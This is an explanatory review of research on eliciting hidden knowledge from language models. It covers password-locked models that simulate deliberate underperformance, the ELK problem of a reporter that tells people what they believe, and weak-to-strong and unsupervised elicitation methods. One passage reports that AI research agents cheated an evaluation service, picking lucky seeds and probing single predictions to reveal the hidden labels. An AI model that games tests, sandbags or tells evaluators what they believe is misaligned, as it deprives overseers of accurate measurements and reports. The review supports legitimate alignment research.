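When training fails to bring out an ability, the method may be weak or the model may lack the ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) ruled out the second explanation by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a certain sentence, the password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker model's poor answers. Then they fine-tuned these locked models without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back.

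The models had about 7 billion weights. The tasks were programming problems, competition maths, explaining bugs in programs, and MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions. On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information and is easier to memorise.

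Recovery also spread to abilities that the demonstrations didn't cover. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned on 512 demonstrations from one subject or difficulty level and tested the model on the others. Performance usually rose as much as it did with demonstrations from every subject or level, though on MMLU this varied by subject. Recovery spread even when each subject had its own password. The researchers suggest that giving correct answers in general is a more natural concept for the model than giving correct answers only in one subject, such as biology.

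Good demonstrations were not always enough. When the task was to explain faulty programs, fine-tuning on the reference explanations left the locked model far below its performance with the password, however many explanations it saw. The gap nearly closed when the demonstrations came from the model it had learned to imitate when given the password. The locked model probably couldn't imitate the reference explanations well, even though they were correct.

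Poor demonstrations were a more general problem. When trained on examples from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama but often did far worse than they could with the password. More examples did not help. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, a method that may underestimate the newer model's abilities.

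The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise good answers. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems, they fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining faults. It did much worse in maths, because the locked model was imitating a model with 1 billion weights that was so bad at maths that there were few correct answers to reinforce. Starting with a few mediocre demonstrations often made the reinforcement learning faster and more successful, so such demonstrations can still be useful if someone can check the answers that follow.

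### How far the lock resembles unused knowledge

A password lock is probably easier to undo than most natural failures. The model only has to learn one rule about when to answer well, and the training that installs the lock also trains it to give good answers. The lock did not hold very well, since fine-tuning on the weak model's poor answers slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on sequences of simple functions, with the password rule in the data from the start, to test whether this made the lock harder to remove. Unlocking these networks took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking networks that had learned the functions first and the lock later, though the number was still small.

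The ability behind a password is also accessible by design. In the password experiments, a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform the task well, and the ability is hidden from testers who don't know that prompt. A prompt that contains a French dictionary would not be a reasonable test of whether a model can translate French words. This definition fits well with the US states that post-trained models stopped naming until the prompt asked for several answers with probabilities. It fits less well with Allen-Zhu and Li's models, which could complete a person's biography but couldn't answer questions about that person after any of the fine-tuning the researchers tried.

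The value judgements that Dierking and colleagues trained out of their models are a closer match, since a little fine-tuning restored them when prompts could not. Forgotten facts look different, because a model may recall one band's bassist but not another's, and no single rule separates the facts it recalls from those it doesn't. Reinforcement learning on factual questions brought out more stored facts, but the gain fell far short of the near-complete recovery of a locked ability.

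Greenblatt and colleagues expect their results to be more informative about deliberate underperformance than about accidental failures. In an accidental failure, the right answers may be much less prominent in the model, so fine-tuning would need more examples. Reinforcement learning could fail too, since a real model might never produce the hidden behaviour during training.

### What the model knows and what evaluators believe

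In these experiments, the researchers always had correct answers to measure success against. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked what happens when people can't tell which answers are correct. They imagine a model that predicts what a camera will record after a series of actions. Some actions tamper with the camera so that the picture looks fine whatever has happened. If the model predicts the picture by working out that someone will tamper with the camera, it has information that a person watching the footage lacks.

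Suppose the camera watches a diamond in a vault. Developers could train a second component, the reporter, to read the model's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would use scenes that people understand and reward the answers people believe to be right. At least two kinds of reporter would do well:

- A direct translator reports what the model itself represents about the diamond.
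- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and says that.

If people label every training scene correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, so training does not favour the direct translator. The reporters differ only when someone has faked what the camera shows, in which case the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Mistakes in the labels make matters worse. If people mislabel 2% of the scenes because the footage fools them, a perfect direct translator matches 98% of the labels but a perfect human simulator matches all of them, so training would favour the simulator. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies the same reasoning to a language model that answers ordinary questions. Even if every training answer is correct, training does not favour a model that tells the truth over one that tells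 questioners what they believe.

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, offered prizes for solutions. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the predicted footage and its answers should depend less on the rest of that state. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the footage. Its answers could vary more with the state without being any more truthful.

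Counterexamples of this kind are deliberately pessimistic. They identify a bad outcome that training doesn't exclude, and whether training leads to it is an empirical question. Pretraining does move a language model towards being a human simulator, though, because it consists largely of predicting what people write. Clymer and colleagues' reward models behaved somewhat like human simulators in that they favoured common misconceptions.

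For stored facts, the problem arises when the trainers' reference answers are wrong. A model trained on text containing both a popular error and its correction may have stored the correct fact. If the trainers believe the error, SFT and reinforcement learning will both train the model to repeat the error.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Nobody can yet test this with people supervising a model that is better than they are at everything. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) instead had a small model supervise a large one in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned the large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers and called its accuracy the ceiling.

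Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{weak}}},$$

where $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the teacher's accuracy and $a_{\text{student}}$ is that of the large model trained on the teacher's labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that merely copied its teacher would have a PGR of zero.

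Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family. Students almost always outperformed their teachers. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text or whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was about as good as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size.

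The result for reward modelling was much weaker, which is discouraging for RLHF. The models had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred, and the PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. In the example above, a PGR of 10% would mean the student got only 63% right instead of 90%.

The students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. In reward modelling, when the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although both were trained to copy their teachers. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of small models are hard for large models to fit.

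To reduce copying, they added a term to the loss that strengthens the student's own predictions even where they contradict the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For chess, a chain of teachers of increasing size worked better than having the smallest teacher train the largest student directly. In reward modelling, first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without any preferences, added 10 to 20 points to the PGR. None of these methods worked on every task.

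A high PGR may also be easier to reach in these experiments than with human supervisors:

- The students had not learned to predict the errors of small models, whereas a language model has had a great deal of practice at predicting people. Burns and colleagues expect a future model to find it easier to imitate its human supervisors.
- Pretraining probably included examples of many of the tasks. For the largest models, five correct examples in the prompt often worked about as well as fine-tuning on correct answers. The relevant ability was therefore never far from the surface.

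Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling used to calculate PGR intuitively as everything the strong model knows, but it is only the model's performance after ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on factual questions, reinforcement learning brought out answers that this kind of fine-tuning had missed. A student with a PGR of 100% could therefore still have knowledge that training hasn't brought out.

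Later work looked for better ways to use weak labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors and concludes that the teacher must be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should not train on the teacher's labels for too long. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes using the teacher's internal states to predict which of its labels are correct, and training the student only on those. Students trained this way matched, and sometimes outperformed, students trained on correct answers in world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. Learning to recognise the teacher's mistakes presumably requires some questions with known answers, so this method suits cases where people can check part of the data.

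### When AI agents looked for a better method

The largest reported improvement came from a search by AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a chat model with half a billion weights as the teacher and the base model Qwen3 4B as the student. The task was again to predict which chat responses people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, working in parallel for five days, reached 0.97 for about \$18,000.

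One of their methods, which reached 0.78, treats the teacher's label as evidence to weigh against the student's own opinion. Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time and prefers response A, while the student gives B an 80% chance of being better. The probability that A is better is then

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} = 0.37,$$

so the student should train on B. (The full method estimates the teacher's reliability separately for each example, then trains the student and repeats the calculation.)

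The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked to a service that held the correct labels and returned the PGR. No such service would be available in the case that matters, where nobody has the correct labels. The agents used the scores to choose methods and sometimes to cheat. Some kept whichever random starting point happened to score best, and others changed single predictions to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

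The agents' best method carried over to separate maths and programming data, so the gain was not limited to one dataset. But when the researchers tried the method from the example above on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training data, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They attribute this to the base model's weak preferences. If the student in the example gave B only a 52% chance, the probability of A would be 68%, and the teacher's label would stand whether or not it was right. They had the model choose A or B in a single token, and they suspect that letting it reason first would work better.

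### Training without any labels

If a weak teacher's labels mainly elicit what the student model already knows, they might be unnecessary. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base models on labels the models had produced themselves. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that are consistent with one another.

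Each example is a claim for the model to label true or false, such as "This solution to the problem is correct." For a set of labelled examples $D$, with claims $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) - I(D).$$

$D_{-i}$ stands for all the other labelled examples, which go into the prompt. The sum is large when the model can predict each label from the rest. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem that are both labelled "true". Without this term, the search might label every claim "true", which would make each label easy to predict.

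The search usually begins with eight randomly labeled examples. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the higher probability given the other labeled examples, and repairs any contradiction this creates. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on.

The repairs are necessary because the penalty for contradictions is small. With $\alpha$ at its starting value of 50, a contradictory pair lowers the score by 2 points, and raising the probability of a single label from 50% to 52% offsets this. After the search, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels or put them in its prompt.

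| Accuracy of Llama 3.1 | Trained on benchmark or human labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on its own labels (ICM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

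On Alpaca, the training labels came from individual people and the test labels from a majority vote of four. The method's 2.5-point lead may therefore come from avoiding individual raters' mistakes, and human judgments still define the correct answers. The blog posts are a better test of whether a model can outperform its supervisors. Five human annotators guessed the author's gender correctly only 60% of the time, while the model reached about 80% without being given any correct labels.

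The model's labels also made better examples than equally accurate labels produced another way. When Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some of the correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the model's, using them as examples gave substantially lower accuracy. Ren and colleagues similarly found that a model did better after fine-tuning on its own wrong answers than on correct answers that contradicted it.

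At a larger scale, the results were mixed. Wen and colleagues used a version of the method to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. According to a reward model built for Claude 4 Opus, this assistant was on average as good as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and programming. When they tested the reward models directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was better on average. On two difficult test sets where most of the other reward models were close to guessing, it got 66% right.

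The method fails if nothing points the model to the intended concept. Wen and colleagues built a set of paired poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing when the only instruction was to judge which poem was better. No unsupervised method could have succeeded, because nothing indicated this preference. A more worrying possibility is that the model has learned the intended concept but another concept is more prominent.

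### Attempts to repeat the result

Researchers outside the original team have had trouble reproducing the method's results. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues ran the published code with settings that the original team confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Someone with correct labels could stop at the peak, but the method is meant for cases where nobody has them. One of Wen's co-authors had repeated the findings with separate code and a different base model, so the original result was probably not a simple mistake.

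Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much simpler methods worked nearly as well. On GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on the base model's first guesses, with contradictions removed, almost matched fine-tuning on correct labels. On Alpaca, a prompt with a single randomly labeled example scored within a point of one with correctly labeled examples. Another simple method puts the model's guesses into the prompt as examples, collects new guesses and repeats. In comments on the original team's blog post about ICM, another researcher trying to replicate the method agreed that removing contradictions seemed to matter most.

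These results make the original gains weaker evidence of deeply hidden knowledge. If a random example in the prompt is enough, the base model mainly needed a cue about what kind of answer to give. A typing error may also have lowered its score, because the published prompts ended with a space, after which Llama tends to predict a number instead of a word. In Shrivastava and colleagues' tests, the base model got about 75% of the blog posts right, compared with roughly 65% in the original work, so any method could add only a few points.

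Another reason the TruthfulQA score may be too high is that the check for contradictions used information about which answers to a question share the same correct label. If three answers must all be true or all be false and one is obviously false, the model can infer that the other two are false. This can't explain the whole score, since Wen and colleagues report only moderately worse results without the check.

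Correct labels had a clearer advantage when there were more of them. The full training sets for GSM8K and Alpaca are more than ten times as large, and fine-tuning on correct labels for them gained about 10 points. The simple methods gained less, and most gained nothing or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size.

### When something is more prominent than the truth

Consistency can't guarantee truth, because false beliefs can also be consistent with each other. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats the pretrained model as a prior, a starting estimate of which behaviours are likely, and proves that methods based on consistency succeed when this prior is close to the process that generated the data. A model that has learned a widespread error from the web doesn't meet this condition on that subject.

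Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods on less convenient data, using prompts and probes with base Llama models. Some methods used no labels, and others learned from an easy task with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that this would carry over to harder tasks.

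In one test, the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points, while extra punctuation or a change of tense in the solution had much less effect. Another dataset contained statements by politicians and others, each labelled for political leaning and factual accuracy. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method's labels matched political leaning better than factual accuracy. The model evidently distinguished the two to some extent, but the methods mostly picked up the more prominent one.

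The methods also had trouble with rare cases. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, only the probe trained on comparing numbers separated malicious commands from safe ones with an AUC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-weight model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-weight one. When the data mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer, the methods' predictions were about as confident for the opinions as for the maths. Combining several methods helped in some tests but not reliably.

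Canavan and colleagues tested a simple method of repeated guessing, which had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less computation. They did not test ICM itself or any method that fine-tunes the model, so the failures they found don't directly refute Wen and colleagues. But ICM also depends on the model settling on the intended concept, and Wen and colleagues tested it mostly on balanced data in which no other obvious concept competes with truth.

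Isolated facts may be difficult for a different reason. A hundred labelled claims about musicians can show a model that the task is to judge truth, but they provide little evidence about who played bass in one little-known band. If the model favours the wrong name, a set of labels can include that error and still be consistent. None of these experiments measured how many such facts the methods recover.

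A failure could also go unnoticed, since people would use these methods where they lack correct answers to check the results. A few human labels may help where people can provide them. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict how people from different countries answer surveys about values, then reran the search with human answers fixed for the four questions with the least confident predictions. Accuracy improved substantially for the three groups with the worst predictions, by 33% for Nigeria, and did not change significantly for the others. People can answer such questions because they concern their own opinions. When the questions concern obscure facts or programs too long to read, people may be unable to answer the ones with the least confident predictions.
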